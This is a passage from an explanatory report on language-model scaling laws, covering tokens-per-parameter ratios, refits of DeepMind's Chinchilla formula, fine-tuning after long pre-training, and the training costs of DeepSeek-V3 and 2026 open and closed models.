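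The evidence is thinnest for the case that matters most, since no run trained a model of the size people actually download on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Only the smallest model reached 10,000. The 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model had a single run at 20.

The team also refitted DeepMind's formula to its own runs. The version fitted only to runs of up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much longer runs would gain from extra text. The recommended models, which rest on DeepMind's original constants, are therefore probably somewhat too small and would need more training text than the table shows. No version of the formula fitted the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

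### Does long training make a model harder to adapt?

Most people use only fine-tuned models, which have been trained further on a smaller set of examples, such as instructions with good answers. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) found that extra pre-training can make the fine-tuned model worse.

"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" (2025) used OLMo-1B because the Allen Institute for AI had published copies of it saved at different points in training. The study fine-tuned each copy on the same data, chose the best learning rate for each and averaged three runs. Before fine-tuning, the copies improved steadily up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test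 of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on the ARC science questions. Its overall performance fell to that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pre-training did not improve the fine-tuned model.

When the team fine-tuned the model to answer questions about images, its performance on images kept improving with longer pre-training, but its score on PIQA got worse.

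Springer and colleagues attribute the decline to the model's parameters becoming more sensitive to change as training continues. They added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models that had trained for different lengths of time. The noise raised the loss more in models that had trained on more text. Early in training, the model improves faster than this sensitivity grows, but later the sensitivity outweighs the improvement, so the loss measured after adding noise falls and then rises with longer training.

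They could derive the turning point exactly in a simplified linear model that learns one feature of its data after another, starting with the strongest. Learning the nth feature, which has strength σ, changes the expected error after noise by at least

(2dγ² − σ) × σ

where d is the width of the model and γ the size of the noise. Learning the feature removes error of σ², but it also gives the noise a new place to do damage, which costs 2dγ²σ. Once the remaining features are weaker than 2dγ², each one the model learns makes it worse after the noise. Fine-tuning is not random noise, but the team proved a similar result for fine-tuning on a sufficiently different task. Limiting how far the parameters can move delays the damage, at the price of learning the new task less well.

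The decline in OLMo-1B began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no decline, but they had trained on at most 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. These experiments don't show whether a larger model would decline at the same ratio, at the same number of tokens, or not at all. Llama 3 8B, at about 1,900 tokens per parameter, falls in the untested range.

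*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo on school mathematics problems and found that, after longer pre-training, small disturbances during fine-tuning can lead to more different models. It measured stability and not quality, so it supports the proposed mechanism more than the practical warning.

### Replies to the objection

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes much of the problem to the learning rate rather than the number of tokens. The usual fall in the learning rate toward the end of pre-training lets the model settle into a region where small changes to its parameters greatly alter its predictions. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run, so the later ones had also trained at lower learning rates, as Springer and colleagues acknowledged.

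SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter open model, helps separate the two explanations. Its developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only at the end. The model's sensitivity stayed flat until the rate fell, then jumped, and the amount it forgot during fine-tuning jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens were the whole cause, both should have grown steadily from the start.

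Rofin and colleagues do not claim to have proved the cause, and they worked mostly with models of 1 billion to 3 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues had also tried to remove this confound by training small models from scratch and lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They still found that longer training made the models more sensitive, but their longer runs also spent more updates at low learning rates, so both results can be right.

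People who adapt open models can help preserve the models' general ability by fine-tuning with a lower learning rate. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models until they fitted the new examples equally well, those fine-tuned with a lower learning rate kept more of that ability. Developers can also help before release by shortening the period in which the learning rate falls.

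Patil and colleagues tested a different remedy in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026). They started fine-tuning on the kind of text used in pre-training and moved gradually to the new examples. In a comparison run, they mixed a fixed share of pre-training text into fine-tuning. Both methods kept strong performance on the new task and reduced the damage from long pre-training. They are easier to use with an open-source model, because its pre-training text is available, while someone who has only the parameters of Llama 3 would have to substitute similar public text.

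The objection therefore limits how far developers should raise the ratio without checking the fine-tuned model. It does not justify returning to 20 tokens per parameter, because even OLMo-1B performed better when fine-tuned after pretraining on 2.3 trillion tokens, a ratio more than 100 times higher, than after pretraining on 1.5 trillion.

### The developer pays once and the users save

In the worked example, the developer spends about $29,000 more on training, and users save about three cents per million tokens when their chips run at full speed. They may save much more when memory limits the chip's speed. The smaller model also fits on a graphics card with 16 GB of memory, while the larger one fits only if the user stores its parameters at lower precision.

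A company that serves its own model keeps the savings from cheaper inference, but when a developer gives the model away, those savings go to whoever runs it. At October 2026 rental prices, training a model like Llama 3 8B costs about $1.2 million more than training a compute-optimal model of the same predicted quality, which is a small sum for Meta but a large one for a university.

Long training has therefore made good small models cheaper to run but more expensive to create. At the same prices, training an 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $15,000 at 20 tokens per parameter and $1.4 million on 15 trillion tokens. A newcomer who follows the cheaper recipe will produce a model that almost nobody has a reason to download, since a better one of the same size is already free. The cheaper recipe still suits researchers who study training itself, and anyone who needs a model for a language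 or subject that the free models do not cover and expects to use it only lightly.

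## 2023 to 2026: testing the rule of 20 tokens per parameter

Developers who deliberately train past the optimum still need to know where it lies to estimate the extra compute. Two of DeepMind's three estimates gave about 20 tokens per parameter, but the third, a fitted formula, gave a much higher ratio. Since 2024, other researchers have refitted DeepMind's data, repeated its experiments on new text and proposed different formulas. The ratio of 20 has held up well on DeepMind's own runs, but researchers still disagree about the best ratio for very large models and for other kinds of text.

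### Refitting DeepMind's runs

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, recovered data on 245 of DeepMind's training runs from a chart in the Chinchilla paper. Each run appears as a dot whose position gives the model's size and training compute and whose color gives the loss. The color scale has only 256 shades, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01.

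The team then fitted DeepMind's formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the recovered runs, leaving out five with extremely high loss, all trained on less than half a token per parameter. The most important change from the published constants was in β, which rose from 0.28 to 0.37.

DeepMind had made two mistakes. It had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made each improvement in the fit look so small that the software searching for the best constants stopped too early. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. DeepMind's paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. An implausibly narrow margin of error should have been a warning. DeepMind gave the exponent for model size as 0.454 to 0.455, a precision that Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would take about 600,000 training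 runs.

The table shows the best number of tokens per parameter that each set of constants implies.

| Constants | At 10²¹ FLOPs | At Chinchilla's budget | At 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed | 50 | 93 | 153 |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 34 | 59 | 93 |
| Epoch AI's refit | 22 | 18 | 16 |

The refit brings the formula into line with DeepMind's other two estimates. It also removes the basis of Takano's complaint that Cerebras had trained on too little text, because he had used the printed constants. For models trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, however, the refit is still consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

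### Why OpenAI's exponent was too high

Porian and colleagues traced the gap between OpenAI's rule and DeepMind's to several choices in OpenAI's setup. When they imitated that setup on filtered web text, they measured a best ratio of 8 to 1,536 tokens per parameter, depending on the compute budget. After they corrected the setup and tuned each model size separately, the best ratio stayed between 14 and 16 at every budget. On a second collection of text, it ranged from 11 to 22.

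They got this result with a learning rate that never fell, so DeepMind's rule does not depend on matching learning-rate decay to the length of each run. The corrected rule also predicts a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's when given the same training compute, although that is more than 20,000 times the largest amount used in the fit.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the disagreement between the two laws to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. This table holds 39 million of the 111 million parameters in the smallest Cerebras-GPT model, but only 2 percent of those in the largest. Leaving it out makes small models look much smaller than they are but barely affects the count for large ones, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute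 than it does.

To test this, Pearce and Song used DeepMind's formula to generate artificial training curves for 20 model sizes from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, the range OpenAI had used, and excluded the embedding table from the parameter count. The best model size then grew with training compute C as C^0.74 using DeepMind's original constants and C^0.78 using Epoch AI's, close to OpenAI's exponent of 0.73. They also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they excluded the embedding table.

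Both studies support DeepMind's exponent of about 0.50, but they used small models, and neither tested the rule at the scale where companies now apply it.

DeepMind's own parameter counts were also unclear. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the size of all 50 models in the Chinchilla paper from their listed layers and widths. None matched the published count, and the gaps averaged 7 percent and reached 15 percent. The best ratio was still about 20 tokens per parameter whichever counts they used.

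They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor raised or lowered the ratio, but it stayed equally flat across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model made the ratio rise with compute, and subtracting a fixed number made it fall. OpenAI made this kind of error with its embedding table. Because the study reused the runs that Epoch AI had recovered, it shows that the rule survives bookkeeping errors but not that it holds for other text or newer designs.

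### Letting size and data interact

DeepMind's formula for loss adds a term for model size to a term for training data, so doubling the training text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one.

Researchers at the Chinese AI company StepFun tested this assumption with about 1,000 models. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, increased model size and training text in steps of about 41 percent and measured how much each step lowered the loss. The gain from extra text depended on the size of the model. They proposed a formula called Farseer:

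L = U(N) + B(N) / D^A(N)

Here U, A and B are all functions of model size, so the rate of improvement from more training text depends on model size. The formula has nine constants, compared with five in DeepMind's. The team fitted it to smaller runs, then predicted the results of six runs outside the fitted range, including one with a 25-billion-parameter model. The average error was 0.50 percent, against 2.68 percent for DeepMind's formula.

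Meta's researchers found a simpler way to let the two terms interact. The Skaling law, which Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Skaling*, adds a single exponent, k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, this is DeepMind's formula. With k below 1, the benefit of extra text grows with model size. Suppose k is one half and extra text cuts the data term from 8 to 4. In a small model with a size term of 8, the sum falls from 16 to 12 and its square root from 4 to 3.46, a gain of 0.54. In a larger model with a size term of 1, the sum falls from 9 to 5 and its square root from 3 to 2.24, a gain of 0.76. With k = 1, the gain would be 4 for both models.

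DeepMind's formula adds a function of N to a function of D, so its mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D is always zero. Videau and colleagues estimated this derivative from StepFun's runs and found that it was mostly negative and never zero. They also considered adding an interaction term to the formula, but the term would have to be negative to match the data, and the formula would then predict that very large models trained on little text get worse as they get larger.

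The team fitted all three formulas to StepFun's runs and to 134 runs of its own. The table gives the average error, in percent, on runs with larger models and more text than any used in the fit. The "cheap edges" columns are for fits to only the smallest models and the shortest runs.

| | StepFun, full grid | StepFun, cheap edges | Meta, full grid | Meta, cheap edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute of the fitted runs (FLOPs) | 5.0 × 10²² | 5.1 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
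| Additive formula | 2.46 | 9.82 | 5.17 | 14.63 |
| Farseer | 2.43 | 2.37 | 3.98 | 4.64 |
| Skaling | 2.31 | 1.51 | 0.70 | 1.15 |

The three formulas perform almost equally on StepFun's full grid, and Skaling does better there only when the formulas are fitted to low-compute runs. These figures come from only ten test runs, seven from StepFun and three from Meta. Farseer also did much worse here than in StepFun's own paper. Meta's team tried StepFun's fitting procedure too and could not get a substantially better result, so it is unclear how well Farseer predicts large runs when other teams fit it.

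The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on both grids. It was between 0.77 and 0.90 on StepFun's runs with computer code and on DeepMind's recovered runs. Skaling was about as accurate as the additive formula on DeepMind's runs. The additive formula is therefore a reasonable description of the runs that produced the figure of 20 tokens per parameter.

### 380 tokens per parameter or 30?

Raising the sum to a power does not change which N and D minimize it, so Skaling's best ratio follows the same equation as DeepMind's, but with different fitted constants. For a budget of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the additive formula fitted to StepFun's runs gives about 380 tokens per parameter, so the best model would have about 94 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. Skaling gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 30, the best model would have about 330 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens.

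Videau and colleagues checked Skaling's answer without assuming any formula. At the best split of compute, adding 1 percent more parameters lowers the loss as much as adding 1 percent more text. They used two smoothing methods to find where this happens in StepFun's runs. With both, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell slowly as compute grew, roughly as C^−0.14 or C^−0.15. Extending these trends to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs also gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter.

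This does not confirm the old rule, because the runs in StepFun's grid stop at 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs, almost 5,000 times below that budget. At the top of the grid, the same trends give very roughly 50 to 140 tokens per parameter, and the ratio comes near 20 only after a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's refit of DeepMind's runs gives about 17 at that budget, so the figure of 380 isn't DeepMind's either.

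Researchers also disagree about how the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with compute. Li and colleagues concluded from StepFun's runs that it rises, and cited the long training of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 in support. That training is weak evidence, since Meta trained its smaller models longer to make them cheap to run. Meta's own grid also gives a rising ratio under Skaling, and Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design.

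The position paper *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the best ratio of tokens to parameters should not change with compute. It derives exponents of one third for both model size and training text from general properties of language models, and these fit DeepMind's and StepFun's runs well. With equal exponents, the best ratio is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_D and c_N are the constants in the data and size terms, so a 10 percent increase in c_D raises the ratio by about a third. Text and model design could therefore change the ratio a great deal even if compute does not.

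Extrapolating to much larger runs is hard even when everyone agrees on the formula. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for other constants for the additive formula that fitted the data at least as well as those found by the usual method. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, and assuming 20 tokens per parameter, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach the same loss, depending on the dataset. A better search narrows the range, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible score still differed by a factor of 75. A single predicted curve can hide this uncertainty, which is a reason for developers to distrust any exact ratio for a run hundreds of times larger than their tests.

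### Repeated text and better text

A high ratio is useful only to developers who have enough text. Muennighoff and colleagues studied what happens when text runs out in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), using models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. They found that reading the same text up to four times was almost as good as reading new text, and that further repetition gradually stopped helping. Their formula for the amount of new text that p passes over U tokens are worth is

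U × (1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−(p−1)/15.4)))

Training on a text four times is equivalent to training once on about 3.7 times as much text, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16.4 times as much. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over the Pile is enough for a model with about 18 billion parameters, and by this formula four passes would be enough for about 69 billion. A small team with limited text therefore has enough data for a larger model than the one-pass figure suggests.

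Liu and Gore go further and suggest that training is limited mainly by the number of updates. If so, developers with enough varied, high-quality text could keep improving a model by reusing that text. Repeating text can also distort measurements of the ratio of tokens to parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek found that the best model size grew with compute as C^0.58 on a web collection of about 30 billion tokens, and attributed this to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.52 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the text.

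If cleaner text lets a model learn more from each token, the constant B in the data term falls, which lowers the best ratio of tokens to parameters as well as the loss. With Epoch AI's constants, a 10 percent cut in B lowers the best ratio by about a quarter. The evidence is mixed. DeepSeek found that higher-quality text needs fewer tokens per parameter, but MiniCPM's developers found that their models did best with more tokens per parameter than DeepMind had recommended, and attributed this to improvements in model design.

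The gain in accuracy from better text is clearer. In the RefinedWeb experiments described earlier, switching from the Pile to filtered web pages raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score by 2.8 points with the same compute. Using 6.7 times as much compute with the Pile raised it by 4.5 points. If accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of compute, the better text gave the same gain as about three times the compute. Loss would not measure this gain reliably, because it also depends on how closely the test text resembles the model's training text.

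*More Compute Is What You Need* (Guo, 2024) argued that a model's quality depends mostly on total training compute and very little on how developers split it between parameters and training tokens. As evidence, Guo noted that Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute. But Meta had also changed the training text between the two versions, and changes like this make it hard to learn much from comparisons between released models.

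### Counting parameters in a mixture of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, "tokens per parameter" is ambiguous because it can refer to all the parameters or only to the active ones. If a model has 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for each token, and is trained on 2 trillion tokens, it has 20 tokens per total parameter and 200 per active parameter.

Training a model with 10 billion active parameters and 100 billion total parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. Running it also takes only 10 billion parameters' worth of compute per token, but requires enough memory for all 100 billion. Comparisons of compute budgets should therefore use the active count, and comparisons of hardware requirements should use the total.

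For a mixture-of-experts model, 20 is not the right target just because a developer counts total parameters or just because it counts active ones. DeepMind measured the ratio on dense models, where the two counts are the same. In a mixture of experts, the developer also chooses what share of the parameters is active, and the best ratio can change with that choice. The trend with compute may differ too. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a published fit for Sparse-NMM, a mixture-of-experts model that handles several kinds of data, in which β is 1.91 times α. With these exponents, ten times the compute roughly halves the best ratio. A developer of a mixture-of-experts model should therefore hold the active share fixed in its test runs and state which count it uses.

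### What a small team should do

Czech and colleagues calculated how much compute a wrong ratio wastes. They recovered the test runs that Meta had used to plan its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train. DeepMind's method, which fits a parabola at each fixed compute budget, gave an optimum with about 60 percent more training text than a direct fit of the whole formula and, since the compute is fixed, a model about 38 percent smaller. Because the loss is nearly flat around the best ratio, this large error wastes only 6.5 percent of the compute.

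For Meta, 6.5 percent comes to $1.4 million by Czech and colleagues' estimate, or $4.7 million at the chip speed and lower rental price assumed earlier. For a run like the largest Cerebras-GPT model's, it is about $2,900. Repeating Skaling's cheap grid with Meta's own runs would cost about $1,200, compared with $5,900 for the full grid. The cheap grid would pay for itself on a run costing more than about $19,000 if it corrected an error this large. For a less expensive run, a team should choose between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter and spend its time on better text. If it expects many people to use the model, it should train a smaller one for longer.

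A larger run, or one on unusual text, justifies some testing. Videau and colleagues recommend training the smallest models on every amount of text, and models of every size on the smallest amounts. The first set of runs shows how fast loss falls with more text, and the second shows how fast it falls with model size. They advertise a saving of about tenfold. That is right for StepFun's grid, where the cost falls from $95,000 to $9,700, but the saving on Meta's grid is closer to fivefold. The cheap grid also has to be fitted with the Skaling formula, because when the team fitted the additive formula to cheap runs alone, its errors on large runs reached 10 to 15 percent.

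Porian and colleagues used an even cheaper design. They trained 16 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, so a single run of each model gave its loss at every compute budget it passed. The experiment took 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about $290 at the same prices, though the real bill would be higher because small models use chips less efficiently. Decaying the learning rate over the length of each run doubles the compute, because each budget then needs its own run. The team spent another 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs on tuning and concluded afterward that less than a tenth of that would have been enough.

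Part of the tuning is choosing the batch size, the number of tokens the model reads before each update. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) splits the data term of DeepMind's formula into separate terms for batch size and number of updates. The fit can then use runs with poor batch sizes, so it needs only 28 percent of the runs in a full search. For a run of D tokens, the best batch is about 0.67 × D^0.57 tokens, or roughly 300,000 for a run of 10 billion tokens.

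Mistakes in the fitting can undo these savings. At a fixed budget, the curve of loss against model size is not exactly a parabola, so the lowest point of a fitted parabola is slightly off. Czech and colleagues found that with DeepMind's constants this error is 0.3 percent when the sizes tested run from half to twice the best one, and 4.1 percent when they run from a sixteenth to sixteen times that size. Real test runs had worse problems, mainly at budgets where the tested sizes were not centered on the best one or the curve was too flat to show a clear minimum. A team should drop such budgets or fit the whole formula at once. For any given α and β, ordinary least squares gives the other three constants directly, so a computer can try every reasonable pair. This also avoids the early stopping that spoiled DeepMind's fit.

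Before the main run, the team can train three models with 20, 60 and 180 tokens per parameter, each using 1 percent of the main run's compute. If 20 is the best ratio, Cerebras's penalty formula predicts that the other two models will have losses about 0.7 and 2.8 percent higher. Both gaps are larger than the 0.35 percent difference between repeated runs of a small model, and the test uses less than half the compute that Meta's planning error would have wasted.

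## 2024 to 2026: what it costs to train a competitive open model

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that beat other open models in the company's own tests and nearly matched closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training it at $5.576 million and shows how the company calculated that figure.

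| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer passages, up to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training (following instructions, reasoning) | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The chips were Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 of them, so pre-training took about 54 days. The $2 per GPU-hour is an assumed rental price. At the October 2026 rates for an H100, the same GPU-hours would cost between $7.6 million and $9.8 million.

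DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Using the active count, the formula 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for pre-training. That is about 140 times the compute of the largest Cerebras-GPT model, but less than a tenth of what Meta used for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 five months earlier. Dividing by DeepSeek's chip-hours gives 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per second per chip, a little below the speed assumed in the earlier cost estimates. DeepSeek trained the model on 22 tokens per total parameter, or 400 per active parameter.

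### How DeepSeek cut the work

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 splits the feed-forward step into many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The layer does this in four steps:

1. It gives every expert a score for the token, by comparing the token's list of values with a list of learned numbers that belongs to the expert.
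2. It picks the K experts with the highest scores.
3. It rescales those K scores so that they add up to 1.
4. It runs the chosen experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by the rescaled scores, along with the output of a few shared experts that every token uses.

Keeping the experts evenly used is difficult. If most tokens go to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects which experts the layer picks but not how it weights their outputs. After every training step, the software lowers the bonus of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. DeepSeek kept only a very small penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

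Training on the same text would have taken 18 times as many operations if every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters. That figure overstates the saving from mixture of experts, because nobody with this budget would have built such a large model without it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain at about twofold, based on earlier studies.

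The other large saving came from using smaller number formats. Cerebras had trained in 16-bit numbers and had trouble with values too small for the format. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, an 8-bit format. Chips of the H800's generation run FP8 at about twice the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, and the numbers take half the memory. Rounding errors can build up in FP8, so DeepSeek used more precise formats for part of the work. DeepSeek describes its run as the first to show that FP8 training works on an extremely large model.

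A mixture of experts also creates a lot of network traffic, because the experts sit on different machines and every layer has to send tokens to them and back. On chips with slow links, this could have canceled much of the saving. DeepSeek wrote scheduling software that sends data while the chips are calculating, so they are rarely idle. The run was also stable, and the team never had to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

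### What the $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek's report says that the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of training text. It values chip time at a rental rate, so it does not show what the company spent on buying and housing its chips. Post-training used reasoning skills copied from DeepSeek's R1 models, and the table's $10,000 does not include the cost of developing those models.

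Other companies that have disclosed enough about their spending spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 10 percent of OpenAI's $5 billion in research and development spending had gone to final runs, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Most of the rest went to scaling tests, generating artificial training text and basic research. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, have since disclosed their spending, and Epoch AI found that final runs were a small share of it too. The difference in actual computation is smaller than these shares suggest, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

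If DeepSeek's final run was also a tenth of its research compute, all of that compute would have cost about $56 million at $2 per GPU-hour, not counting staff, running the models for customers and other expenses. Z.ai spent 58 percent of its budget on research compute in the first half of 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown as repeated by Awesome Capital (2026). At the same proportion, DeepSeek's total would be nearly $100 million. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, because DeepSeek has not published the shares and research on one model also serves the next.

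Press reports in November 2025 gave a similar figure, $4.6 million, as the cost of training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking model. *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* (Lv, 2025) quotes the chief executive, Yang Zhilin, as saying that the number was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it.

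A low cost for the final training run matters most to a team that already has a working recipe. DeepSeek published much of its recipe, so another team could skip some of the experiments. That team would still have to get the software working on its own chips, prepare trillions of tokens of text and pay for any run that fails.

### Open and closed models in 2026

Developers disclosed less about the leading models of 2026 than DeepSeek had about V3. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but the company has not said how many are active or how much text it trained on. One outside estimate is that 50 billion are active. If that is right, every 10 trillion tokens of pre-training would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs and cost about $5.7 million at the chip speed and lower rental price assumed earlier.

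On December 4, 2026, Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, a rare disclosure for closed models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's compute and that some models had used far less than that. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it cannot see their data. The total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

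A commenter on that post, Vladimir Nesov, revised his estimates after the announcement. He now guesses the Claude Opus 4 models have about 450 billion active parameters and trained on about 60 tokens per active parameter, which gives 7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. He thinks the larger Claude Fable 5 may have exceeded the ceiling, and he assumes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for it.

| Model | Access | Compute (FLOPs) | Rent at $2.74 | Basis |
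|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Open-weight | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $72 million | Compute disclosed by Meta |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Open-weight | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $7.6 million | Chip-hours disclosed by DeepSeek |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | Open-weight | not known | $4.6 million (as reported) | Press figure, not confirmed by Moonshot |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Open-weight | 9 × 10²⁴ | $17 million | Estimate, assuming 30 trillion tokens |
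| Most Claude models of 2026 | Closed | below 10²⁶ | below $190 million | Ceiling disclosed by Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4 models | Closed | 7 × 10²⁵ | $140 million | Commenter's guess |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Closed | 3 × 10²⁶ | $570 million | Commenter's guess |

The rents are only for comparison, since none of these companies buys chip time at hourly list prices. If the guesses are roughly right, a leading closed model of 2026 took between 8 and 30 times as much compute as a leading open one. The difference in total spending is even larger. Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, puts Anthropic's expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models.

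### The same result for less compute each year

Researchers use the term "algorithmic progress" for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given result. It includes improvements in model design, training algorithms and training text, but not cheaper chips.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how quickly better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given loss. It uses 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on passages from Wikipedia and the Wall Street Journal. The paper fits DeepMind's formula for the loss to these models, letting each parameter and training token count for more the later a model's release date. It estimates that the compute needed halved about every 8 months, with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months. A halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold reduction per year. Growth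 in compute still contributed more than better algorithms to the total improvement over the period.

The estimate covers pre-training loss alone, and it ends in 2023. To follow progress on harder tests, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. The method assumes that each model has a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and that the model's score is

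score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent and α sets how steep it is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The computer adjusts all the values until they reproduce 1,324 known scores as closely as possible. Since many models took several of the tests, the method can compare two models that never took the same one.

On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. To separate algorithms from compute, the team used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share one recipe and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone, which averaged 0.168 units for every 2.7-fold increase. Frontier models gained about 0.30 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. Dividing 0.30 by 0.168 and converting the result from 2.7-fold steps into a single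 multiple shows that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

That sixfold figure has a range of 1 to 50. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a twentyfold one, and the team could not explain the difference. The result supports a fall of several times a year, but not a precise rate. It also supports attributing roughly half of the yearly gain in capability to algorithms.

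Jared Kaplan, lead author on OpenAI's 2020 scaling study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. He published the company's record of pre-training loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), on the day Anthropic disclosed its compute ceiling. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low compute figures to rapid algorithmic progress and argues that training compute is no longer a good indicator of what a model can do.

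His data also show that capability can improve without lower pre-training loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, because reinforcement learning after pre-training had improved. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. Conversely, the evaluation group METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching jump in capability. The two companies measure loss on different text, so their loss curves can't be compared.

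### How much came from the 20-token ratio

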